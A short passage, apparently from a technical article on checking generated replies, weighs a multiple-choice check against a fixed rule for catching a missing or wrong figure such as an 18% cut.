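Of these remedies, the multiple-choice check is the most likely to catch a missing amount, and it can also catch a wrong one. But whoever writes the options must know that the cut was 18%, and a developer who knows that could use a fixed rule instead. The check is more useful for facts that a reply can express in many ways, such as why a bridge collapsed.
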